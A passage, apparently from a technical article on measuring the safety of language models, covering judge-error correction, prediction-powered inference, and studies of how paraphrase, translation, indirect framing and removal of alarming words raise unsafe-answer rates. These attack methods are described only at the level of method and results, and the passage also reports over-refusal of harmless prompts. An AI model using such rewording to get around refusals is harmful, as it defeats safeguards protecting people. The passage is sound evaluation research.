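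The formula can also give a negative unsafe rate for a very safe model. If a judge with a specificity of 95% reports an unsafe rate of 2%, the formula gives −3.5%. The specificity is probably higher than 95% on this model's answers, many of which may be short refusals that no judge would flag. At rates this low, even a small error in the specificity affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that the judge must do better than guessing. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the denominator is zero and the judge's verdicts contain no information about u.

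Developers have to estimate both error rates from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If the judge scores n answers, and people have labelled n₀ safe and n₁ unsafe ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − u)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/n₀ + u² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

With 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels (180 safe and 20 unsafe), the corrected estimate of 10% has a 95% interval of about ±4.5 percentage points. Judging 100,000 answers would narrow the interval only to ±3.7 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from those 200 labels.

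### Error rates that vary

The formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled answers as on the rest. Suppose a developer measures 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on answers to plain prompts, but specificity is only 85% on answers to transposed ones. If the true unsafe rate is 10% for both types, the judge flags 13.5% of the answers to plain prompts and 22.5% of the answers to transposed ones. Correcting both with the plain-prompt figures gives 10% and 20.6%. The developer would conclude that transposition doubled the target model's unsafe rate, when it had no effect on the model.

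*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives some idea of how much judges' accuracy varies. People labelled 6,642 answers that four open models gave to direct requests and to four kinds of attack. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, one judge scored 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests correctly, and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. The title overstates the problem for a whole benchmark, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to score. The four judges tested also date from 2024. Still, accuracy differed between attacks and models, which is a reason to measure it separately for each combination.

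Agreement between judges also depends on the topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges gave similar scores to answers about violence. In another category, Claude Haiku marked most answers unsafe, with the explanation that a model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges were more lenient.

A judge's errors can reverse a comparison if they depend on the target model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from an examination-style benchmark. The questions were unrelated to safety, but they had known answers, so Fiedler could check the result. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the two judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and their raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5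 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models increased the error and put Gemma 33 and 22 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. On mathematics questions, where the judges seemed about equally good for both models, the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two models that were practically tied.

A developer who compares models should label some answers from each, because the judge's error rates may differ between models. This risk may be greater when the judge and target are related. Li and colleagues used Hy3 to score Hy4-Preview, which, judging by its name, is a later model in the same family. Hy3's error rates could be different on answers that resemble its own.

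False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts just as successful attacks do. At a specificity of 95%, 20 safe answers have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt and keeps the answer most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, the attack had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. A person should therefore read the flagged answer before a developer reports that an attack worked.

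### Variants of one intent

A benchmark with 200 intents and five variants of each has 1,000 prompts, but a model that writes fake reviews for one variant is more likely to do so for the others. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same intent. With k variants per intent, the variance of the unsafe rate is larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the *design effect*,

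1 + (k − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the 1,000 prompts provide as much information as about 294 independent ones. Even with a perfect judge, an unsafe rate of 10% then has an interval of ±3.4 points, not the ±1.9 calculated by treating all 1,000 prompts as independent. Writing 50 variants of each intent would require ten times as many prompts but raise the equivalent number of independent ones only to 329. Adding new intents helps far more, since 1,000 different intents with one prompt each would count as 1,000 independent prompts.

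The value of 0.6 is only an example, but variants are clearly correlated in practice. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 12% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, drew an unsafe answer in at least one of five versions. If the versions had been independent, the range would have been 26% to 58%. Part of the correlation may arise because the study used the same translation software for three of the four reworded versions.

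The simplest way to get a valid confidence interval is to resample intents instead of prompts. The developer draws 200 intents at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, takes all five variants of each and calculates the unsafe rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Near-duplicate intents should count as one. When comparing two models on the same test, the developer should use the same intents for both in each draw.

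*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combined resampling with the correction for judge errors. GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and people had labelled 164 pairs to measure its sensitivity (87%) and specificity (97%). In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers drew 82 papers with replacement, drew new values of sensitivity and specificity to account for the uncertainty from having few labels, and applied the correction formula. A safety benchmark can use the same procedure but resample intents instead of papers. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure still assumes constant error rates across all pairs.

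### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and the developer adds the judge's average error on that sample to its rate on the rest:

estimate = judge's rate on all other answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

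Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of 1,000 answers. On another 200, chosen at random, it flags 32 (16%) and people find 25 (12.5%) unsafe. The judge's rate there is 3.5 points too high, so the estimated share of unsafe answers is 13.5% − 3.5%, or 10%. The human labels alone would have given 12.5%, because this sample happened to contain more unsafe answers than usual.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

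estimate = human rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on the others − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The developer chooses the weight that minimizes the variance, so a poor judge has little influence. The next table uses a true unsafe rate of 10%, a different intent for every prompt, and the same error rates as before.

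| Method, with 200 human labels and 1,000 judged answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±4.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ with λ of about 0.55 | ±3.0 points |

In this example, correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. On an easier benchmark, however, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help.

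The methods also depend on different assumptions. If people label a random sample of all answers, prediction-powered inference gives the right average even when the judge errs more on some prompt types, because the sample contains those errors in the right proportion. It fails if the developer adds extra unsafe answers to the sample. In a sample that is half unsafe, the example judge would flag 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too few, and the estimate would be 16% instead of 10%. The correction by sensitivity and specificity would still give 10%, since neither rate depends on how many unsafe answers the sample contains. PPI++ also did better than the shared correction in Fiedler's biology comparison. It put the right model ahead, but by about 14 points when the true difference was 4.8, so no method fully corrected the errors of such a weak judge.

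None of these methods corrects an unrepresentative set of prompts. The human labels come from answers to the benchmark's prompts, so they measure only how often those prompts lead to unsafe answers. Estimating the rate in real use still requires real prompts or reweighting.

### A sample report

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report what they estimate, how they corrected the estimate, how accurate the judge was for each model, and which sources of error the interval includes. The table applies these recommendations to an invented fake-review benchmark and adds the prompt details a reader would need.

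| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Unsafe rate of one model on transposed fake-review requests from one generator |
| Prompts | 1,000, made from 200 intents with five variants each |
| Prompt audit | 140 read by two people: 118 kept the intent, 10 were ambiguous, 12 had lost it |
| Judge | Model and version, full instructions, and the name of the model that wrote the criteria |
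| Human labels | 200 answers, one random variant per intent, from two people who did not see the judge's verdicts |
| Sensitivity | 18 of 20 unsafe answers flagged: 90% (95% interval 70% to 97%) |
| Specificity | 171 of 180 safe answers left unflagged: 95% (91% to 97%) |
| Uncorrected unsafe rate | 13.5% |
| Corrected unsafe rate | 10.0% (5.5% to 14.5%), by prediction-powered inference |
| Sources of error in the interval | Choice of intents, choice of variants and the limited number of human labels |
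| Failed tasks | 62 answers never reached the reviews; counted as safe |
| Comparisons with other models | Only with separate human labels for each model, and the same intents in every resample |
| Not covered | Other generators, other harms, and how often real users send such requests |

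## Holding the intent fixed and changing the wording

A developer can find out how much wording contributes to a model's unsafe rate by writing each intent in several forms and sending them all to that model. If the intents, judge and settings stay the same, and the rate varies more between forms than between repeated runs of one form, the wording must be responsible. An unchanged rate is weaker evidence that wording has no effect, because the model may fail on different intents in each form and still fail equally often.

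### Average, worst form and union

Let uᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gives an unsafe answer to form j of intent i, and 0 otherwise. With n intents and k forms, a developer can summarise the results in three ways:

average = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ

worst single form = maxⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢⱼ

union = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ uᵢⱼ

The worst single form is the highest unsafe rate among the forms. The union is the share of intents for which at least one form gets an unsafe answer. Suppose a developer writes 100 requests for fake reviews in three forms each, and the model fails on 10 requests in the first form, 12 in the second and 8 in the third. The average is 10% and the worst single form is 12%. The union can range from 12%, if the failures overlap as much as possible, to 30%, if no request fails in more than one form.

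The average describes a user who picks a form at random, while the union describes one who tries every form. The worst single form helps show whether one kind of wording, such as translation, is a weakness across all intents. The union is never lower than the other two measures, and adding forms can raise it but never lower it, so a union over five forms is not comparable with a union over ten.

### Five forms of 370 requests

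Zhou and colleagues used this design to test 370 harmful requests, each in its original wording and four new versions. The requests concern physical harm, cyber abuse and fraud (100 each) and violent wrongdoing (70). The researchers prepared all the versions in advance, so every model received identical text. If they had asked each model to translate a request and then answer it, a poor translation could have been mistaken for caution. They ran the models at temperature 0, the setting with the least random variation, and cut answers off at 256 tokens.

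| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed language | Indirect framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. The researchers made 20 comparisons, testing each new form against the original for each model. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose outcome changed and checks whether the changes go mostly in one direction. After a correction for running 20 tests, six comparisons were significant, and only one showed an increase in unsafe outcomes. That was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests changed from safe to unsafe and 2 changed from unsafe to safe.

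The other 14 comparisons don't establish that wording had no effect, because the test would usually have missed a small one. In a typical comparison, only 26 requests changed outcome. With so few, the test had an 80% chance of finding an effect only if the changes split at least as unevenly as about 20 in one direction and 6 in the other, a net change of roughly 4 percentage points.

New wording can also lower the unsafe rate without making the model more cautious. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate fell on the Chinese requests even though it refused only 58.6% of them, compared with 71.4% of the originals. If no answer was both a refusal and unsafe, the share that was neither rose from about 14% to 34%. Some of those answers may have been too vague to help anyone. Others may have reached the 256-token limit before they became harmful, in which case a longer limit would have made the Chinese version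 look less protective.

### Failures that move between requests

The next table gives the three summaries for each model. The averages are calculated from the rates above. A request is newly unsafe if the original got a safe answer and at least one new form did not. The last column comes from a separate run on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and shows how many the model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one new form.

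| Model | Original | Average | Worst form | Union | Newly unsafe | Newly refused, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

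The union exceeds the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 points, so different forms elicit unsafe responses to different requests. Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing only the original wording underestimates unsafe behaviour. This holds for the union, but for three of the five models the average over all forms is lower than the rate for the original wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 14.9% on the original wording overestimates its average and underestimates its union, so a developer has to decide which of the two the score is meant to estimate before calling it biased.

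The study reports that the 95% interval for the gap between union and worst form excludes zero for every model. This is a weak test, since the gap can't be negative and is positive if even one request fails in another form but not in the worst one. The size of the gap is more informative. It was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the least consistent model. It refused 38.6% of the requests in some forms but not in others, compared with 15% to 18% for the two GPT models.

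Repeated attempts could produce new failures even without new wording. To check this, the researchers sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers were worded differently, but the judge's verdict never changed, so repetition produced no new failures among the 370 requests (95% interval 0% to 1.0%). For these two models, random variation in the answers can't explain the 9.2% and 6.2% that became unsafe after rewording. The check left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap, and the result applies only at temperature 0. Services often run models at higher temperatures, where repetition alone could add failures.

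Judge errors are harder to rule out. A judge will often give the same verdict, right or wrong, on five similar answers to the same prompt. Answers to five different wordings vary more, so false alarms can add up across the wordings, as they do over repeated attacks.

GPT-4o served as a second judge for 250 of the answers. The reported counts imply that it agreed with Claude, the main judge, on 14 of the 21 answers Claude had marked unsafe. If GPT-4o was right about the other seven, Claude's false-alarm rate was about 3% per form, and over four new forms, false alarms could account for most of the newly unsafe requests. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Claude agreed more closely with the human labels than with GPT-4o and did not flag some answers that GPT-4o did. Still, a person should read the newly unsafe answers, of which there are only 34 for GPT-4o-mini, before a developer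 relies on the union.

The choice of forms also limits the result, because all the new versions except the indirect framing came from the same translation software. Without the indirect framing, every model's union was still above its original score. The indirect framing alone added 1.1 to 4.6 points for the three models with reported figures. On average, one randomly chosen form found 53% of the requests in the union, and three forms found 85%. A sixth form that exposed new failures would lower these shares, so they don't show that three forms are enough for another benchmark.

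### New refusals of harmless prompts

New wording also made models refuse harmless prompts that they had answered before. This happened with 6% to 18% of the XSTest prompts, while 5% to 13% of the harmful requests newly drew unsafe responses. Rewording therefore seems to make models less predictable in both directions rather than simply weakening their safety training. However, the harmless and harmful prompts cover different topics, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Many XSTest prompts are also harmless only because a word has a second meaning or the user is speaking figuratively. Translation software may give such a phrase its literal, violent meaning, and it would be reasonable for a model to refuse the result.

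Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied the same problem on a larger scale in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They took 2,000 prompts from three over-refusal datasets, generated five variants of each, and kept about 10,000 prompts in all. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They used the model's representations of the words and its confidence in predicting them to score how differently it had processed the refused prompt and its neighbours. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals scored above the threshold for a severe contradiction, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

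That contrast shows why an over-refusal rate doesn't measure consistency, but the size of the contrast is uncertain because the score depends on quantities whose scale may differ between models. The check on intent was also loose, since a variant passed if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the source prompt, and prompts that close can still differ in intent. To pass as harmless, a variant needed a middling score, between 0.30 and 0.70, from a set of safety classifiers, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

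### Adding detail and adding warnings

Wang and colleagues wrote each of 120 harmful intents in four versions, abstract or specific, with or without a *risk cue* (an explicit mention of the kind of harm involved). Comparing versions of the same intent shows the separate effects of specificity and the risk cue, and whether the two interact. The next table applies the same design to an example about fake reviews.

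| | No risk cue | Risk cue |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Assess a request for restaurant reviews by invented customers. | Assess a request for restaurant reviews by invented customers, which raises a risk of deception. |
| Specific | The manager of a new restaurant wants ten short reviews by invented customers before opening night. Assess the request. | The manager of a new restaurant wants ten short reviews by invented customers before opening night, which raises a risk of deception. Assess the request. |

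The researchers tested 25 models and compared two versions of a request only if the model had correctly identified the intent of both, so a model can't have answered one version only because it hadn't understood it. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Change to the prompt | Pairs | Refusals | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding detail | 2,335 | −17.5 (−30.8 to −6.8) | +10.7 (+2.0 to +23.8) |
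| Adding a risk cue | 2,348 | −9.8 (−23.0 to +4.7) | −0.4 (−9.2 to +15.6) |

Specific prompts got fewer refusals and more unsafe answers. The increase in unsafe answers just missed the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple tests, but it was clear under a second statistical method. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the increase, which was still 9.3 points among pairs that differed by at most 35 words. In a smaller experiment with 60 intents, adding only constraints to the prompt lowered a general safety score about as much as adding every kind of detail.

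The increase in unsafe answers averaged 10.7 points but differed widely between model families. It was 54 points for Gemma, 36 for Phi, 32 for Falcon, 28 for Baichuan and 19 for Qwen. For the other seven families with usable pairs, including Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, the change was at most about 4 points.

Risk cues also had opposite effects on different model families, which the small average effect hides. Adding a cue raised unsafe answers by 43 points for Gemma and 50 for Baichuan, and lowered them by 9 to 14 points for Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and Yi. These figures are rough because several families consist of a single model. The interval for the overall effect includes both a fall of 9 points and a rise of 15, so the study doesn't establish that alarming language makes no difference. It does give reason to doubt that such language reliably makes models refuse, since refusals fell on average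 when the researchers added it.

The results depend on how strictly one defines understanding. When pairs counted only if a model recovered every field of the intent record in both versions, 766 pairs remained, and the increase in unsafe answers fell to 3.7 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 17.8. The labels are also uncertain. In a sample with many borderline cases, people agreed with the study's final labels on whether an answer was unsafe 76.5% of the time. Random labeling errors would mostly make a difference harder to detect, but errors could create a false effect if the models that assigned the labels tended to rate longer, more detailed answers as more harmful.

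A more basic problem is that the prompts ask models to evaluate something risky, not to help with it. Wang and colleagues wrote them this way so that they could publish them safely. As with the fake-review examples in the table, a model can answer such a prompt by explaining why the request is dishonest. That answer helps nobody deceive diners, so the model doesn't need to refuse. The study shows that detail changes how models respond to discussions of harmful requests, but the effect on requests for actual help could be larger or smaller. Its harmless prompts were also too easy to reveal much about over-refusal, since models refused only once in 2,000 answers.

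### Why the DiagSafe contrast is not paired

The largest differences come from studies that changed more than the wording. Li and colleagues found unsafe rates 1.9 to 8.4 times as high on DiagAttack as on DiagBase, with a median of 5.3. Their later tests of newer models gave similar results.

| Model | DiagBase | DiagAttack | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.3% | 20.2% | 6.1 | 16.9 points |
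| Hy4-Preview | 3.9% | 30.6% | 7.8 | 26.7 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 20.9% | 2.2 | 11.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.8% | 47.5% | 8.2 | 41.7 points |
| Kimi-K3 | 14.9% | 53.5% | 3.6 | 38.6 points |

The ratios depend heavily on the starting rate. Qwen3.8-27B has a higher ratio than Kimi-K3, but Kimi-K3's rate rose by more than twice as many percentage points. Both columns are worth reporting, but neither measures the effect of rewording a fixed set of requests.

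A paired comparison would match each DiagAttack prompt with the plain prompt it came from. DiagBase as a whole also contains conversations and jailbreak templates. If plain messages are easier to refuse than these, the reported ratios are too small. Conversations give a model several chances to fail, because one unsafe reply makes the whole conversation count as unsafe. The effect of the templates is less clear, because they raised the unsafe rate of some models and lowered that of MiniMax-M3.

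Selection for attack potential probably has the opposite effect and makes the ratios too large. Any rewrites that became more harmful than their sources would also make them too large. These biases could partly cancel out, but the published rates for the two sets aren't enough to determine by how much.

A different mix of harms probably does not explain the whole gap. Kimi-K2.6's unsafe rate rose from 3.0% to 36.7% for child safety and from 15.4% to 47.1% for intellectual property, and other models also did much worse on DiagAttack within the same category. Transposing prompts into complicated tasks may well cause much of the gap. Li and colleagues could measure this effect by reporting the unsafe rate on the plain source prompts and comparing each prompt with its rewritten version.

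### The dispute over triggering cues

Golchin and Wetter report that the mean unsafe rate of ten models on AdvBench rose from about 4% to 88% when they rewrote the requests without triggering cues. They conclude that models refuse these requests mainly because of the alarming words and that existing benchmarks overstate safety. The increase is far larger than any difference in the study of five fixed forms, even though both studies used requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and tested three of the same models.

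GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. As the judge, it was instructed to rate an answer safer if the rewritten prompt had lost the original intent. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on the model to detect its own mistakes. If GPT-5.1 failed to detect a change in intent when rewriting a request, it may well have missed it again when judging the answer.

The judge also received different instructions for the two sets of answers. For the rewrites, it had a description of the original harmful intent and counted an answer only if it was both unsafe and practical. For the original requests, it rated only safety. The 4% and the 88% were therefore measured differently, though the difference didn't necessarily favour the conclusion, because the practicality requirement made the standard for rewrites stricter in one respect.

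*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning could move the rate of answers judged harmful by more than 20 percentage points. Small differences in phrasing mattered more than whether the judge made one overall decision or answered several narrow questions. Even a 20-point judging error would leave most of the 84-point increase unexplained.

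The starting figure of 4% is less certain. In Golchin and Wetter's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no unsafe answers to the original AdvBench requests and very few to those from HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues measured a rate of 15.1% for the same model on original requests from the same two benchmarks. They used a different judge, selection of requests and settings, any of which could explain the difference. The increase after rewording would still be very large if it started from 15% instead of zero.

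GPT-5.1's verdicts on whether an answer was safe matched the majority of three experts in 90 of the 100 cases checked (95% interval 83% to 95%), while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 82% on average. The judge seems to have done about as well as a single expert, because agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one other person. If three people agree pairwise on an average of 82% of yes-or-no questions, they are unanimous on 73%, and each agrees with the majority on about 91% on average. This comparison slightly favors the experts, since each expert's own vote is part of the majority. Golchin and Wetter compare the judge's result directly with the 82% and conclude that it did better than the experts agree among themselves.

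The 90% agreement may also overstate the judge's accuracy, because most answers in the sample belonged to one class. Still, judge errors at the rate found in this check can't explain the main result. Even if all ten disagreements were false alarms on rewritten requests, the unsafe rate would fall only from about 88% to 78%. The experts assessed answers, though, and a harmful answer doesn't prove that the prompt asked for the same thing as its source.

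### Explaining the different results

The studies made different changes to the prompts. Paraphrase and translation usually keep the alarming content, because a request to steal data is still a request to steal data in Chinese. Zhou and colleagues therefore didn't test the effect of removing that content, except perhaps in some of the indirect framings. Wang and colleagues added warnings to prompts that already stated a risky aim, and a warning may have no effect if the model has already detected the aim. Neither result contradicts the claim that removing triggering cues makes models more compliant. But the rewriting that led to the 88% also changed more than the alarming words, including the setting of some requests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cues either.

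Another possibility is that the rewritten prompts no longer asked for the same thing. If models still failed on only 4% of the intact prompts and the judge marked every answer to a broken prompt unsafe, about 87% of the prompts would have to be broken to reach a rate of 88%. That seems implausible, given that the judge was supposed to rate such answers safer. A smaller share of broken or strengthened prompts could still have inflated the result. To measure by how much, people who don't know the study's purpose could compare the rewrites with the source prompts.

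Selection for difficulty is a good explanation for part of the DiagSafe gap but a poor one for the 88%, because that figure counts one rewrite of each request whether or not it succeeded. Golchin and Wetter developed the rewriting method on AdvBench and HarmBench, so they could have fitted it to those benchmarks. But they found a similar increase on StrongREJECT, which they had not used to develop the method, after removing the prompts it shares with AdvBench.

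Paraphrasing the AdvBench prompts changed the unsafe rates of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by less than 2 points each, and all three models were also tested in the experiment on triggering cues. This is evidence against memorisation of the published wording as the main reason for the refusals, because paraphrases should then have caused many more failures.

Part of the increase therefore likely comes from real reliance on alarming words, but nobody has measured how much. Framing has had much smaller effects in other work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that presenting prompts as real or as graded shifted a safety measure by at most 5 to 6 points, and that the effects depended on the judge.

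An experiment could separate the alarming words from the other changes by crossing the two, as in this table with invented unsafe rates.

| | Original setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words kept | 4% | 50% |
| Alarming words removed | 20% | 88% |

In this example, removing the words adds 16 points in the original setting and 38 in the new one, while changing only the setting adds 46. A researcher who measured only the 4% and the 88% might attribute the whole increase to removing the words. For fake reviews, the alarming word could be "fake". "Write ten fake reviews of my restaurant to post online" and "Write ten reviews of my restaurant by customers I made up, to post online" are the same request in the same setting.

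The researcher could also remove the alarming content in steps. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), which studies over-refusal, has a model rewrite a text at three distances from the original. The closest version keeps every person, object, event and action, the next may drop one of them, and the last may drop any number. In a test with harmful requests, only the closest version would be a fair comparison, because dropping an action could remove the harm. The researcher could also run the same steps on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, to test whether the words alone cause refusals. If a model refuses "How do I report fake reviews?" but answers the same question without the word "fake", that word must have caused the refusal, since neither version asks for anything harmful.

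## Comparing the scores with other measures of safety

Experiments with wording show what changes a score, but a developer also needs evidence from outside the benchmark. The benchmark's scores should agree with good measures of the same property, differ from measures of other properties, and predict how models behave after release.

### Rankings and rates

Suppose a developer tests five models on fake-review requests written by people, on fake-review requests generated by a language model, and on a harmless test of instruction following. The figures are invented.

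| Model | Unsafe rate, human-written | Unsafe rate, generated | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 4% | 35% | 72% |
| C | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| D | 9% | 55% | 85% |
| E | 12% | 60% | 90% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

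where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Only B and C change places between the two sets of requests, so ρ is 0.9. But the average unsafe rate is 6.4% on the human-written requests and 40% on the generated ones. A company that releases only models with a rate below 10% would accept four of the five on the first test and none on the second. A rank correlation ignores the size of the rates, so even a perfect one can't show which rate is closer to real use.

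The generated requests rank the models in exactly the same order as the instruction-following test in the last column, so they may mainly measure whether a model can complete a complicated task. Alternatively, models that follow instructions well may really be less safe. Five pairs of scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Five models are also too few for a precise correlation. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, 5 have a correlation of at least 0.9 with any given ordering, so unrelated tests would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time. For example, Li and colleagues tested five newer models, whose average unsafe rate was 7.5% on DiagBase and 34.5% on DiagAttack. The two rankings of these models have a correlation of 0.7, which unrelated rankings would match or exceed about 12% of the time.

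### Generated and human-written reading tests

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared generated tests with ones carefully made by people. They chose two reading tests. CondaQA has questions about what a negation in a passage implies, and DROP has questions that require counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. Both include versions with small edits to the passages or questions. Most of these edits change the right answer, so a model that only matches words will fail on some versions.

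GPT-4-Turbo wrote new questions and edits for passages from the original tests. The researchers read 16 outputs at a time, revised the instructions, and checked the final instructions on at least 100 outputs. One researcher judged 421 questions and 926 edits. With the final instructions for DROP, all 16 questions in the small sample were valid, but only 88.7% of those in the larger sample were. For CondaQA, 72.8% of the questions in the final check were valid. A developer who stops at a small, perfect sample will probably overestimate the quality of the prompts.

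Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated items with the originals, shown in random order. In four of six types, they rated the generated items valid more often than the originals. For CondaQA questions, for example, the rates were 64.5% for generated items and 58.1% for originals. If validity meant only following the guidelines, the generated tests would have been about as good as the human-written ones.

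Scores from five models showed a difference that did not appear in the ratings. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and word-overlap F1 for DROP.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
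| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Models scored about 21 points higher on the generated version of DROP than on the human-written one, but ranked in the same order. On CondaQA, the rank correlation between the two versions is −0.3. When a model had to answer a question correctly for all four variants of a passage, Llama did best on the human-written version (51.2%) and worst on the generated one (36.4%). Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones even for ranking models. But the percentages fit 22 correct groups of 43 and 16 of 44, so the 95% interval for Llama's 15-point drop is roughly ±21 points. The change in order on CondaQA could be due to chance, but the gap on DROP is too large and consistent for that.

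The generated questions may be easier partly because of how the two sets were selected. Gill and colleagues kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which removes ambiguous questions, and they did not collect new answers for the original questions. Unlike the generated questions, DROP's original questions also had to be ones that an older model, BiDAF, could not answer.

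This result applies to safety prompts in that readers can approve generated items that are much easier or harder than the originals, but it doesn't show which direction the difference would take. An easy reading question is one a model can answer, whereas an easy safety prompt is one it can identify as a request to refuse. A generator that softens requests may make a safety test too easy, and a filter for attack potential may make it too hard. People can also agree on the correct answers to reading questions, but they often dispute the line between safe and unsafe. To find out what a safety generator has changed, a developer would have to write requests for the same intents by hand and run the same models on both sets.

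### What existing safety benchmarks correlate with

Human-written safety benchmarks often disagree with one another, which makes them a weaker standard for comparison. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the property each is meant to measure. They dropped eight whose rankings looked unreliable, including four on which the best model barely beat the median one. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly ranked the models similarly, but many correlations among benchmarks of refusal, of bias and of recognising unsafe content were close to zero or negative.

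Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks question by question, using a standard model from educational testing,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's level on some property and b is the difficulty of the question. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers first with one θ per model for both benchmarks and then with a separate θ for each. If two benchmarks measure the same property, separate values should hardly improve the predictions. The table shows the gain in AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

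| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate values |
|---|---|
| Same capability | 0.012 |
| Same safety property | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |
| Ethics and a capability | 0.012 |

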